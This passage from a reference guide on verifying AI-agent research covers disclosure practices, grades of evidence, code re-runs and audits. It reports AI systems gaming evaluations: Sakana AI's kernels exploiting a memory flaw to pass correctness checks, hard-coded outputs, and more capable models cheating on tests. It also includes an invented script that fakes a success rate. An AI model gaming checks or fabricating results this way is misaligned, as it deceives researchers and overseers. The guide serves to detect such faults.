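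When automation is low to moderate, a short statement names the tool, the task and how the author changed the output. For moderate use, authors can also write one such statement for each research task. High automation calls for a full record in a lab notebook, including the prompts, the documents given to the model, its outputs, the model versions, and dates and times. This record is close to the execution log on Ding and colleagues' checklist, but it is of little use to readers unless the authors publish it.

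The levels depend on human review for some tasks but not others. Summarising literature is moderate if a person reviews the summary and high if no one does, while agent-based coding is high in either case. A researcher who follows the guidelines would therefore document an agent's work thoroughly, but might not state whether anyone had read its code.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (*Frontiers in Genetics*, 2026), Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock argue that an agent cannot be an author because no one can hold it morally responsible, so the human authors must oversee it, disclose what it did and answer for the work after publication. They say the disclosure should explain the agent's precise contribution, such as whether it designed or executed the experiments, and give the system's name, model, version and training data. Authors will often be unable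 to describe the training data because, as Ding and colleagues note, developers are especially secretive about it. Resnik and his co-authors would put the main points in the methods section and further details in a supplement.

Resnik and colleagues also argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless, and could therefore count as research misconduct under US federal rules, which cover reckless as well as intentional acts. They concede that charging a scientist with misconduct over an AI agent's actions would be unprecedented, and that the line between recklessness and negligence needs clearer guidance.

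### A project that disclosed its failures

A reader who sees only a successful paper cannot tell how many attempts came before it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports all four attempts in a project at the research group Lossfunk. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled steps from generating ideas to outlining the paper, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text.

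Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two existing methods for planning in simulated environments. It ran into computing limits after 1% of the training steps and switched to a simpler, more familiar method. A paper based on that code could have described an experiment that never took place. The fourth idea, on detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, became a paper at Agents4Science, which accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit.

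The report names the main causes of each failure, and Trehan and Chopra released their prompts and selected outputs. This gives readers a rough idea of how reliable the system was and what tends to go wrong with it, which they could not get from the accepted paper alone. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they state in their limitations that they did not release the complete system.

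A disclosure checklist can omit important human checks, even in a project as unusually open as this one. The conference required a checklist of AI involvement at each stage. Trehan and Chopra rated the experiments and analysis as at least 95% AI and described the human role there as supplying access tokens. But their longer report mentions that the project produced degenerate output, which went unflagged until a person intervened at the evaluation stage. For the writing, the checklist mentions a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing, while the report describes two rounds of editing with Claude Code, one to tone down overoptimistic claims. These interventions may well have been under 5% of the work, but they greatly affected whether the paper was right.

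The number of attempts can also be ambiguous. The report's summary table lists two runs for the successful idea, but its limitations section describes a single implementation run for each idea. Authors who disclose a number of attempts should explain what they counted as an attempt.

### The case against long disclosures

One objection to disclosure rules is that few authors follow them. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimated that, at that point, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

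The estimate is uncertain because detection methods can mistake formulaic writing, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text, and cannot separate light polishing from wholesale generation. Some policies were also too new to have affected the papers. Still, there is little sign that the policies made much difference. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is about what one would expect if policies had no effect, assuming that journals with and without one publish similar numbers of papers. Disclosure has risen, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the data do not establish that policies caused the rise.

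Other counts are higher. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles, or 2.5%. Mohapatra and Pruthi found them in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, both computer science conferences with established policies. None of these studies measured how often authors accurately report what they checked.

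Vague rules may be part of the problem. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies, and that none of the four major societies behind many of them specified which details to include. SODA 2027 also required disclosure, but Kretschmer, who served on its programme committee, considered the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few of those who meant well gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences should require more detail.

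A dishonest author could still lie, but specific claims are easier to check than general ones. If authors state that they ran forty configurations and that the log is in the repository, an editor can open the log and count them.

The stigma attached to disclosure is harder to address. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues cite studies in which disclosing AI use lowered readers' trust, and a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, suggests that authors may fear that a polished manuscript will score lower if it discloses AI use, and that awkward English will prompt questions about why they did not use AI. The view that unreviewed AI research is reckless adds to the pressure not to disclose, because honestly reporting that no one has read the code can seem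 like admitting recklessness.

The evidence on how disclosure affects trust is mixed, however. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers without a disclosure speculated about who had written an abstract, while a disclosure ended their suspicions and increased trust. Readers still gave the lowest ratings to abstracts written entirely by AI. One proposal in the global consultation is to require a statement from everyone, including those whose AI use did not exceed the threshold. A missing statement would then no longer be ambiguous, and having one would not make a paper stand out. Critics reply that this singles out AI among research tools and gives every author another form to fill in.

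Some researchers consider it excessive to document every check, and some would say that close oversight defeats the purpose of an agent that works alone. Resnik and colleagues answer that researchers should not sacrifice accountability and reproducibility for efficiency, particularly while agents still make mistakes and ignore instructions. Authors can also reduce the burden by keeping the disclosure statement short and linking to the evidence. Kretschmer's two-sentence disclosure for *On AI Disclosures* names the model, lists what it did and states that a human wrote all the text. Software can save prompts, versions and logs automatically, so most of the longer record need not take the author much time.

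The person who did the checking should write the account of what they checked. If the agent drafts it, the reader is again relying on the agent's own report.

### A model statement

The statement below is this reference's own example for the invented spam comparison. A reader would not learn from it that the script leaves out the 50 unlabelled messages, but would learn that nobody had looked for that kind of error.

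> An AI agent (Model X, version 2.1) chose the test messages and the metric, wrote and ran all the code, and drafted this report on 3 November 2026. It tried classifier B with 40 settings. We report the setting with the best score on the test messages, so 91.2% is probably too high. R. Osei re-ran the final script on a separate machine and got the same figures. No one has read the code or tested the classifiers on new messages. The agent's log has a two-hour gap, so we cannot rule out further attempts. The code, data, prompts and log are in the linked repository.

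## How much can a reader conclude before anyone has checked the code?

A reader learns from the model statement that R. Osei re-ran the spam script and that no one has read the code. Whether that is enough depends on the reader's purpose. A colleague looking for ideas to test can start from a result that may turn out to be wrong, but a company about to replace its spam filter needs more evidence that the result is right.

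### Grades of support

The table lists five grades of support devised for this reference. The last column shows the most ambitious use a careful reader should make of a result at each grade.

| What has happened | What the reader knows | What the reader may do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has written a report | An agent gave this answer to this question | Follow it up |
| The authors have also released the code, data and logs | Others can check the result | Cite it, labelled "unaudited" |
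| Someone has re-run the code outside the agent's environment | The code produces the reported numbers | Cite the numbers, labelled "re-run but not audited" |
| Someone has audited the code | The code does what the report describes | Build further work on it |
| Someone has replicated the result | The claim holds with new data or a separate implementation | Act on it |

A result is *preliminary evidence*, which is a reason to check further but not to rely on the conclusion, until someone audits the code or replicates the result. This applies even to results that someone has re-run. Osei re-ran the spam script and got 91.2% again, but still had no way of knowing that it skipped 50 messages.

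How much evidence a reader needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Trying classifier B on one mailbox for a day carries little risk and is easy to undo, so the agent's report alone could justify it, whereas a change to medical treatment may need several replications. A result also doesn't have to pass through the grades in order. If a second team writes its own program, collects new messages and finds the same advantage for B, the claim has good support even if no one ever checks the agent's code.

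A reader who has only the report can check whether its numbers agree with each other and whether the conclusion follows from them. These checks catch a minority of faults. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science worked mainly from the text of the papers. Chen and colleagues found that these reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore had detected. Most of the reviews that caught something had noticed a contradiction within the paper.

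Confirming one part of a report also gives a reader little evidence about the rest. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 presented accurate tables from an experiment's result files alongside three unsupported claims about the paper, including a wrong account of what one script was for. There was no obvious difference in tone between the accurate material and the unsupported claims. This is a single case, but someone who had checked the tables could easily have trusted the claims as well.

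A reader who has the logs can try to trace each number to the run that produced it. Failing to find the source is only weak evidence that the number is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a cautious program to do this tracing. It certified only 23% of the numbers they tested, but people judged most of the others traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A successful trace shows that the number came from the right run, though the run may still have been a bad experiment.

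### Grades and tiers of verification

Ding and colleagues rank checks by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. Their ranking has eight tiers. Formal proof checkers are at the top (Tier I), followed by executable tests (II), physical measurements or simulators (III), cited sources (IV), proxy scores (V), human experts (VI), logs or agreement between agents (VII), and the model's own judgement (VIII).

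These tiers describe the strongest check that a field allows, whereas the grades describe what someone has done to check a particular result. Even in a field with excellent tests, an agent's report rests on Tier VIII until someone uses them. Formal proofs are the exception, because the proof checker audits them.

The two rankings seem to conflict on code audit. An audit relies on expert judgement, which Ding and colleagues place four tiers below an executable test because an agent can mislead a person more easily. The grades still put audit above re-running the code, because a re-run is a narrower check.

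One system can also earn different tiers for different claims, so readers should grade each claim separately. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an astronomy agent decides where to point a telescope. Follow-up observations test that decision (Tier III), but nothing in the process tests the agent's interpretation of the light it records. Similarly, a program may find an equation that predicts new data well, but this does not show that the equation is a law of nature, because many others might fit the same data. Ding and colleagues warn that a system's best-checked claim often makes its weaker claims seem more credible.

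### The lack of a common scale

As of December 2026, no journal, conference or standards body has adopted a single scale for rating how well a result has been checked. Researchers have proposed several, and "level 3" means something different in each. In Barnes (2026), *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, a level 3 result is one that the original authors have reproduced from their own published instructions. In Li (2026), *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, it is one supported by independent data or an independent laboratory. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, it is one that has passed tests for data leakage and similar errors.

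The scales measure different things. Barnes's scale rates how well researchers controlled and recorded the agent's work. The lowest of its six levels requires version control and tests that cover most of the code. Higher levels add publication with an AI-use statement, reproduction, a full history of prompts and changes, and a second analysis built with a different AI agent. The top level requires independent researchers to attest publicly that they have regenerated the result with several agents.

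Barnes stresses that even the top level does not show that a result is true, since the observations may be corrupt or the agents may all have introduced the same bug. None of the six levels explicitly requires anyone to read the code line by line. This is surprising because Barnes drew on a software security standard whose highest level requires independent code review by several trusted people.

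Li asks what wording the evidence permits. After a computational test with proper controls, an author may write that a model or simulation supports the claim. A causal claim requires evidence that the effect holds up when researchers intervene. With each claim, the author should also state a stronger one and say that the evidence does not support it. One of Li's examples is an automated laboratory that many people credited with discovering 43 new materials. The defensible claim is that the laboratory made a set of target compounds under specified conditions. Further checks are needed to establish whether those compounds were new.

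Li calls the gap between a claim and its evidence "epistemic debt". Authors can close the gap by gathering more evidence or by weakening the claim. The second option suits unaudited results especially well because it takes an author a few minutes of rewriting.

### An experiment run by Claude Code

In February 2026 a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, posted an experiment on "deliberate epistemic uncertainty". The idea is that an AI model will behave more openly if it can never tell whether a situation is real or a test. The user described the idea to Claude Code, which turned it into a simpler experiment, ran it, evaluated the results and wrote nearly all of the post.

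In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each did 50 advisory tasks, such as planning a marketing strategy. Some prompts contained a planted "note from a previous session" that recommended something improper, such as favouring the company's own products. Some contained a paragraph warning the model that its inputs might be part of a test. Each model did every task with and without the note and with and without the warning, for a total of 400 runs. Before answering, the models had to list three possible biases or improper impulses. Other Claude agents then scored how well each list identified the planted note, from 0 to 3.

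The post is unusually open about how the work was done. It begins by stating what Claude did and how little the user did. It presents the result as a proof of concept and lists limitations that include the small sample, the scorers' knowledge of the hypothesis and the use of Claude to score Claude. In a separate note, the user estimated their input at about two hours and described mistakes Claude made. Neither text mentions anyone reading the code.

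The counts below follow from the post's percentages. The p-values, which the post does not give, come from a two-sided exact test.

| Responses to the planted note | Without warning | With warning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude clearly identified the problem (score of 2 or 3) | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o clearly identified the problem (score of 2 or 3) | 26 of 50 | 41 of 50 | below 0.01 |
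| Claude identified the note as planted (score of 3) | 27 of 50 | 41 of 50 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4o identified the note as planted (score of 3) | 2 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0.16 |

Claude's improvement is borderline at the lower threshold, which the post uses for its primary result. If the warning did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. GPT-4o's gain of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 12 to 48 points. GPT-4o followed the planted advice in 3 of 50 runs with the warning, compared with 15 without it. This may be the post's most solid finding, since deciding whether a model followed the advice takes less judgement than scoring its list of biases.

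The post concludes that the effect is "robust across both models tested, though much larger for Claude". Claude's gain is larger only at the strict threshold. At the lower one, GPT-4o's gain is three times Claude's. Neither threshold shows a statistically clear gain for both models.

Another main finding conflicts with the scores. According to the post, GPT-4o never questioned whether the planted note was legitimate. Yet nine GPT-4o responses received a score of 3, which meant that the response explicitly identified the note as planted from outside. Either the scorers were too generous or the finding is wrong, and a reader would need to see the responses to find out which.

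Besides creating uncertainty, the warning included instructions to report any impulses that conflicted with the models' values and to treat transparency as more important than compliance. A model may report more problems simply because the prompt asks it to. The experiment had no condition with these instructions but without the uncertainty, so it cannot show that uncertainty caused the improvement. This design flaw would remain even if auditing and re-running the code confirmed that it does exactly what the post describes.

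A reader can find all of these problems by reading the post closely, but not the data quality issue, which the user left out of the post's limitations and mentions only in a separate note. It affected 68% of the runs, or about 272 of the 400, and only one of the eight Claude agents that scored the responses flagged it. The user does not explain in the note what went wrong or whether it was corrected before the final scoring, so the issue may have made no difference or may have distorted every figure in the table.

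The code might settle the matter, but the post's sentence offering code and data ends with "repository link" in brackets, which looks like an unfilled placeholder. Without a working link, the post stays at the lowest grade. The user had kept detailed log files and could have raised the grade by publishing them with the code and data.

The result is still worth following up. An easy next experiment would keep the instruction to report problems and remove the warning about tests. Someone proposing this experiment could describe the original result as Li recommends: "In an unaudited experiment, GPT-4o identified a planted instruction more often after a paragraph that warned of tests and asked for openness. This does not show that uncertainty was the cause."

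### The effect of the prior error rate

Before looking at the details of a report, a reader can ask how often similar systems produce faulty results and how many separate claims the conclusion needs. Suppose the conclusion needs three claims, and each independently has a 21.2% chance of being faulty, which is the overall fabrication rate in FabScore's sample. The chance that all three are sound is 0.788³, or about 49%. At the 0.4% rate of the FARS papers, it is about 99%. With ten claims, the chances are about 9% and 96%. Equally polished reports can therefore deserve very different levels of trust, so authors have good reason to name the system they used.

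The assumption of independence is unrealistic because claims in the same paper usually share code and data. FabScore found no faults in 75 of the 144 papers, but if faults were independent, a paper with the average number of claims, about 48, would almost certainly contain at least one. About half of all claims in the MLR-Agent papers were fabricated, but half of those papers contained no fabrication, so most of the claims in the other half must have been fabricated.

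If faults clustered completely, so that a paper's claims were either all sound or all faulty, the chance that three claims were all sound would be 78.8% instead of 49%. The true figure is probably between these. When faults cluster, finding one should also make a reader more suspicious of the rest of the paper. In the LessWrong experiment, a single error in how the agent stored or read the responses could have affected all the scores.

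The 21.2% rate is also probably too low. Excluding the claims that FabScore could not verify raises it to about 30%, and at that rate three independent claims would all match the code 35% of the time. A claim can match the code and still be wrong, so even a 99% chance that all three match would not mean a 99% chance that the conclusion is true.

### The double-standard objection

Other scientists rarely audit code that people write, so demanding an audit when an agent writes it may seem unfair. *Why Scientific Papers Should Still Be Written by Humans* (2026) argues that researchers should verify their results and hold AI to the same standard. It points out that simulations contain programming errors and researchers misremember papers, yet no one concludes that science should do without simulations or researchers.

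Human research is often hard to audit too. Brodeur et al. (2026) studied papers from journals that enforce data sharing, a sample they call highly selective, and even there only about 30% of papers provided the raw data and the code that cleaned it. Agents may also be the better programmers. According to The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, many scientists are amateur programmers, and language models often write better code than the average amateur. Chen and colleagues applied FabScore only to AI-generated papers, so their results don't show how those papers compare with human ones.

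The objection is right about the standard. The grades of support depend on what someone has checked, so a human-written script that no one else has read or run should also be labeled "unaudited".

An agent's code does not necessarily deserve the trust that readers usually give human code, because there may be no one who can explain it. Human code usually has an author who can, although that is no substitute for an audit. The Transmitter warns that coding assistants make it too easy for researchers to produce code they do not understand. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Code Plagiarism and AI Create New Challenges for Publishing Integrity* (2025) says that most researchers know enough English to take responsibility for AI-written text, but may not know enough about software to do the same for code.

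The speed of AI agents makes the problem worse. Barnes observes that agents can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while a person may need days or weeks to validate them. Even if agents made no more errors per study than people do, they could produce many more studies than anyone has time to check.

An AI agent's log can be complete, which makes its work easier to check than a person's in one respect, but someone else still has to check it. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, the researcher Andy Hall describes using Claude to extend an older paper with new data, and says he did little beyond what the AI told him. Another researcher then audited the new paper independently, so readers did not have to rely only on Claude and Hall for the results.

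## What does re-running the code outside the agent's environment involve?

Re-running the code usually takes the least work of the outside checks, because it requires neither new data nor a close understanding of the program. But it is easy to do badly, because a checker who copies too much from the agent's machine may also copy the fault the check was meant to find.

### The procedure

In the model statement, R. Osei re-ran the spam script on a separate machine. A careful re-run takes five steps:

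1. Obtain the code, the raw data and a pinned list of software, which gives the exact version of every package the agent used. Package names alone are not enough, because default settings can change between versions.
2. Build a clean machine on which the agent has never worked. It can be a new computer or a virtual one. Install only what is on the list, and write down the hardware.
3. Leave behind everything the agent computed, such as saved predictions and half-processed data. Leave its credentials behind too, since a script that can still log in to the agent's storage account may fetch files that nobody has disclosed.
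4. Decide how far each number may differ from the report and still count as a match.
5. Run every stage from the raw data, then compare every number in the report with the new output.

The fourth step has to come before the fifth because someone who chose the tolerance after seeing the result would be tempted to widen it. If Osei only scores B's saved answers, the result should match exactly, since counting labels involves no chance. If Osei also trains B again, its accuracy might come out at 90.6% instead of 91.2%. B's reported lead over A is 3.2 percentage points, so a tolerance of half a point would be reasonable. The new result would narrowly fail at that tolerance but pass if the tolerance were a full point.

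If retraining a large model costs too much, the checker can start from the agent's saved model, but should say so, because the re-run then covers only the scoring.

### Seeds, hardware and hosted models

Even with the same seed, a program may not give the same result twice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digits of the sum. In standard arithmetic on most machines, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between GPU models and sometimes between runs. Over a long training run, these differences can grow until two copies of B label some messages differently.

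Speed measurements are even more fragile. A speedup compares a new program with an existing one, so it can shrink when someone improves the existing one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its agents' programs with an older collection. The two projects used different versions of the underlying software and timed their programs differently, so their speedups are only roughly comparable.

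Hosted models run on a company's servers, and the company can update or withdraw them regardless of any pinned list on the checker's machine. The LessWrong experiment described above relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and nobody can collect its responses again without access to the same versions. If the user had published the responses, a checker could at least have repeated the scoring and the arithmetic. Authors who use hosted models should therefore save every response and record the exact model version.

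Re-running means executing the code the agent already wrote, whereas an agent asked to repeat the study may write different code. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents*, a second run of one agent, with some added instructions, produced an average speedup of 1.22x, compared with 1.56x in the first. The ranking of the different set-ups stayed the same. Repeating the study in this way shows how much the agent's work varies, but not whether the original code produced the 1.56x speedup.

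### How a result can depend on the agent's machine

Suppose the spam agent made a cleaned copy of the test messages in an early session and dropped the ones it could not parse. The final script loads this copy, but the released files include only the raw messages. On a clean machine, the script stops with a "file not found" error, and the checker learns that the report left out a step.

Saved results can cause a less obvious error. The agent corrects a mistake in B and runs the script again, but the script loads B's old predictions from disk and scores those. The report then describes the corrected classifier but gives the accuracy of the faulty one. When the checker deletes the saved predictions and re-runs the script, the accuracy changes.

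The scoring script matters most, because an agent that can edit it can change what counts as a correct answer. A checker who runs the edited script on a clean machine will get the agent's number again, so the checker should use a copy that the agent could not change. The execution log should also be stored where the agent cannot write to it, because an agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake.

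### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote *kernels*, small programs that carry out an operation on a GPU. The kernels were written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programming, and each had to do the same calculation as PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, in less time. For each of the 250 tasks in the public benchmark KernelBench, the system wrote many kernels, tested whether their answers were right, and used the faster ones as examples for the next round.

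Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported that Sakana AI promised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch for common operations. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, the project page by Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), listed speedups of up to 381x for one operation and 147x for another.

Sakana AI had also released more than 17,000 of the kernels, which let outsiders test them and find problems within days. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the failure to a subtle bug in the code.

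By 24 February Sakana AI had said in a statement, which Halfacree quotes, that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code and so avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases". The system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had since made the evaluation code more robust and would revise the paper, and it apologized to readers for the oversight.

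Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit that fits this account. The test computes the right answer with PyTorch, which leaves that answer in the GPU's memory. The kernel's output is assigned to the same memory, but the kernel writes nothing there, so the test reads PyTorch's answer and marks the kernel correct. The kernel also gets an excellent time because it does no work.

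Sakana AI missed this form of cheating even though it had already caught the system doing something very similar. Halfacree's original article, written before the correction, mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

The outsiders exposed the fault because they tested the kernels independently. Re-running the whole project on a clean machine, including Sakana AI's evaluation code, could have produced the same false speedups.

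#### The corrected figures

Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. He told Nikkei Asia that he expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or at most a doubling of speed, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

In the revised report, Lange and colleagues thank the user who helped to identify the exploit and give a median speedup of 1.34x across all 250 tasks. The summary leads with 1.52x, the median for the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch. Excluding the other tasks necessarily raises the median, although the report states both numbers. A copy of the project page from November 2025 still showed the uncorrected claims of 381x and 147x.

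The revised report kept some speedups of 50x or more, including one for multiplying by a diagonal matrix. A later paper from the company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, explains that such figures can come from flawed benchmark tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues (September 2025) tested a newer system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the more than 80 flawed tasks.

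One of the flawed tasks was multiplying by a diagonal matrix. This only requires scaling each row by a single number, but the benchmark's PyTorch code did it in a needlessly slow way. The newer system's kernel gave the right answer and was 51 times as fast. The speedup is real, and a re-run on any suitable machine would reproduce it, but it mainly shows that the PyTorch code was a weak baseline.

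*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* later reviewed the original system's kernels for 59 tasks. A language model read the code of the fastest kernel for each task and moved on to the next fastest if it found cheating or if the kernel only called PyTorch's own functions. It accepted a kernel for 52 of the tasks, and these kernels had an average speedup of 1.13x. The researchers did not run them, so the speedup still depends on Sakana AI's own timings.

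#### A check against the hardware's limits

A reader can rule out some claims about speed without running the code. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an Nvidia H100. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so a report of a kernel finishing in less than about 0.138 milliseconds must contain an error.

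The test cannot detect more modest cheating. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* used a similar limit to screen its own agents' kernels, but this caught few cases of cheating because most of the kernels involved were still slower than the physical limit.

### CODECHECK and the economics data editors

Some researchers already re-run other people's code routinely. In the CODECHECK scheme (Nüst and Eglen, 2021), an author supplies code, data and instructions, and a volunteer called a codechecker tries to run the code. If something breaks, the codechecker tells the author instead of fixing it, and the author sends a new version. The codechecker then writes a certificate that describes what they ran and includes the resulting figures or tables, and deposits the certificate in a public archive.

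A check generally takes two to five hours of the codechecker's time, including work on the certificate. Running the code may take much longer, in some cases days. At this rate, checking all 166 FARS papers would take about 330 to 830 hours of human work.

The standard for a certificate is deliberately low. In an April 2026 talk, also titled *CODECHECK*, Eglen and Nüst (2026) said they check whether the code generates the expected number of output files. They do not check what the files contain or whether the code is valid, though readers can inspect the output themselves. The slides list "Very easy to cheat the system, but who cares?" among the limitations. Accepting that risk makes sense when the aim is to encourage scientists to share working code, but it suits agent-run research less well, because an agent may take a shortcut that the human authors don't know about. Anyone who adapts the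 scheme for such research should add the comparison of every number.

If the code fails and the author asks the agent to fix it, the agent may change the analysis as well as the broken line. The rule about repairs should therefore also require the checker to keep both versions of the code and look at what changed.

The American Economic Association (AEA) makes re-running code part of publication. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, its data editor assesses whether authors have complied, partly by checking reproducibility. The checks began in 2019 at a laboratory that trains undergraduates to do most of the work, and they take place after a journal has conditionally accepted a paper. Early checks matter most for confidential data, such as a company's private email, because there may not be another chance to run the code.

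The laboratory now handles about 400 articles a year, according to the AEA Data Editor. Even at CODECHECK's two to five hours per article, that would take 800 to 2,000 hours, or up to about one full-time job. The real figure is probably higher, because many articles go through more than one round.

### How often human-written code works for someone else

These schemes also suggest what to expect of code written by people. The AEA's laboratory has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 rounds per manuscript. Eglen and Nüst said in their talk that they had not yet failed a reproduction, but the researchers whose code they checked could correct it along the way. The common errors they list are mundane, such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer, missing instructions and missing software packages.

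Neither record is a reproduction rate for published research in general, because these authors worked with a checker who could ask for corrections. Most of the papers Brodeur and colleagues studied, by contrast, lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned it, so a complete re-run was impossible.

A failed first attempt is therefore weak evidence against an agent's result. The only cause may be a missing package, as is often the case with human code. A run that finishes but gives a different number is much more worrying.

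### Hardcoded results

Code with a hard-coded answer will give the same result when it is re-run. In the September 2025 paper, Lange and colleagues show a kernel that was supposed to put its input through a series of calculations, the last of which always produced the same value. The kernel skipped the calculations and wrote that value directly, running 124 times as fast as PyTorch. It passed the benchmark's test and would pass again on a clean machine.

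More capable models may cheat on tests more often. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, GPT-5.2 produced between 104 and 139 kernels with constant or precomputed output in each set-up, while weaker models rarely did so. Counting all the kernels that passed the tests would have raised the average speedup in one set-up from 2.85x to 5.34x. When the researchers told a smaller model not to cheat, cheating fell in two of four set-ups and rose in the other two.

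A checker can catch the crudest cases by changing the data and running the code again. If Osei shuffles the correct labels among the 1,000 test messages, B's accuracy should fall sharply, but a typed-in 91.2% would stay the same. The script that skips the 50 unlabelled messages would also pass this test, because it does compute its answer from the data, so someone has to read the code to find that fault.

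## What does a line-by-line audit involve?

An auditor reads the code to find out how each reported number came about. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) lists three jobs a scientist would give an auditor: checking the code that computes a result, checking that the reported result follows from that code, and checking the data the analysis starts from. Re-running the code does the second job, but the other two require someone to read the code and look at the data.

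### Tracing each claim to the code

An audit can follow six steps:

1. List every claim in the report that depends on the code. Include sample sizes and descriptions of the method as well as results.
2. Trace each number back to the line that first produced it.
3. Read the code that loads the data, splits it into training and test sets, leaves items out, computes the metric and runs the baseline. Compare each part with the report.
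4. Look for typed-in constants and random numbers in places where the code should be measuring something.
5. Compare the execution log with the text, including the number of runs.
6. Write down which files and claims nobody checked.

In the second step, the auditor has to look further back than the results file. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that a script can recreate a table by reading numbers saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' FabScore accepts an image file as evidence for a figure only if it also finds the underlying data.

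Authors can help the auditor find the code behind each result faster. Dong and colleagues had authors fill in a row for each table and figure, giving the script, the command that runs it, the expected output and how far the numbers may differ from that output. An agent could fill in these rows for its own paper, but the auditor should use them only to find the code.

The third step usually takes the most judgement. In the spam comparison, the auditor would check whether any message appears in both the training and test sets, how the script scores unlabelled messages, and whether classifier A got as much tuning as B.

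An auditor who finds a mismatch between the log and the text should keep reading, because the cause may be that the experiment itself differs from the one the paper describes. When FabScore used Claude Code, the human experts disagreed with its verdict in 25 cases. In 18 of them, FabScore had classified the problem as a misreported result, but the experts found that the experiment did not match the paper.

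The last step protects authors as well as readers. If the code for a claim is missing, the auditor should record the claim as unverifiable rather than fabricated, since a missing file does not prove that anyone made the number up.

### A script with a typed-in success rate

The example below is invented, but it resembles the Agents4Science paper, described earlier, whose script added noise to a fixed 0.85. An agent has written a controller that steers a robot through mazes. Its report states that on 500 test mazes the new controller reached the exit within 50 steps in 84.6% of attempts, with a spread of 2.2 points over five runs, and that the old controller managed 71.0%. This is the script:

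```python
 1  import json
 2  import numpy as np
 3
 4  mazes = json.load(open("test_mazes.json"))
 5  mazes = [m for m in mazes if m["solvable"]]
 6  rng = np.random.default_rng(42)
 7
 8  def success_rate(mazes):
 9      """Share of mazes the new controller solves within 50 steps."""
10      return rng.normal(0.85, 0.02)
11
12  rates = [success_rate(mazes) for run in range(5)]
13  print("New controller:", round(100 * np.mean(rates), 1))
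14  print("Spread:", round(100 * np.std(rates), 1))
15  print("Old controller:", 71.0)
```

Anyone who runs it on a clean machine gets 84.6, 2.2 and 71.0. Line 6 fixes the seed, so the numbers match exactly every time. The spread even looks like the ordinary variation of a real experiment. An auditor who traces the claims finds something else:

| Claim | Where it comes from | What the auditor finds |
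|---|---|---|
| 84.6% success | Line 13, from line 10 | The average of five random numbers drawn around 0.85 |
| Spread of 2.2 points | Line 14, from line 10 | The result of the 0.02 typed into line 10 |
| 71.0% for the old controller | Line 15 | A typed-in number |
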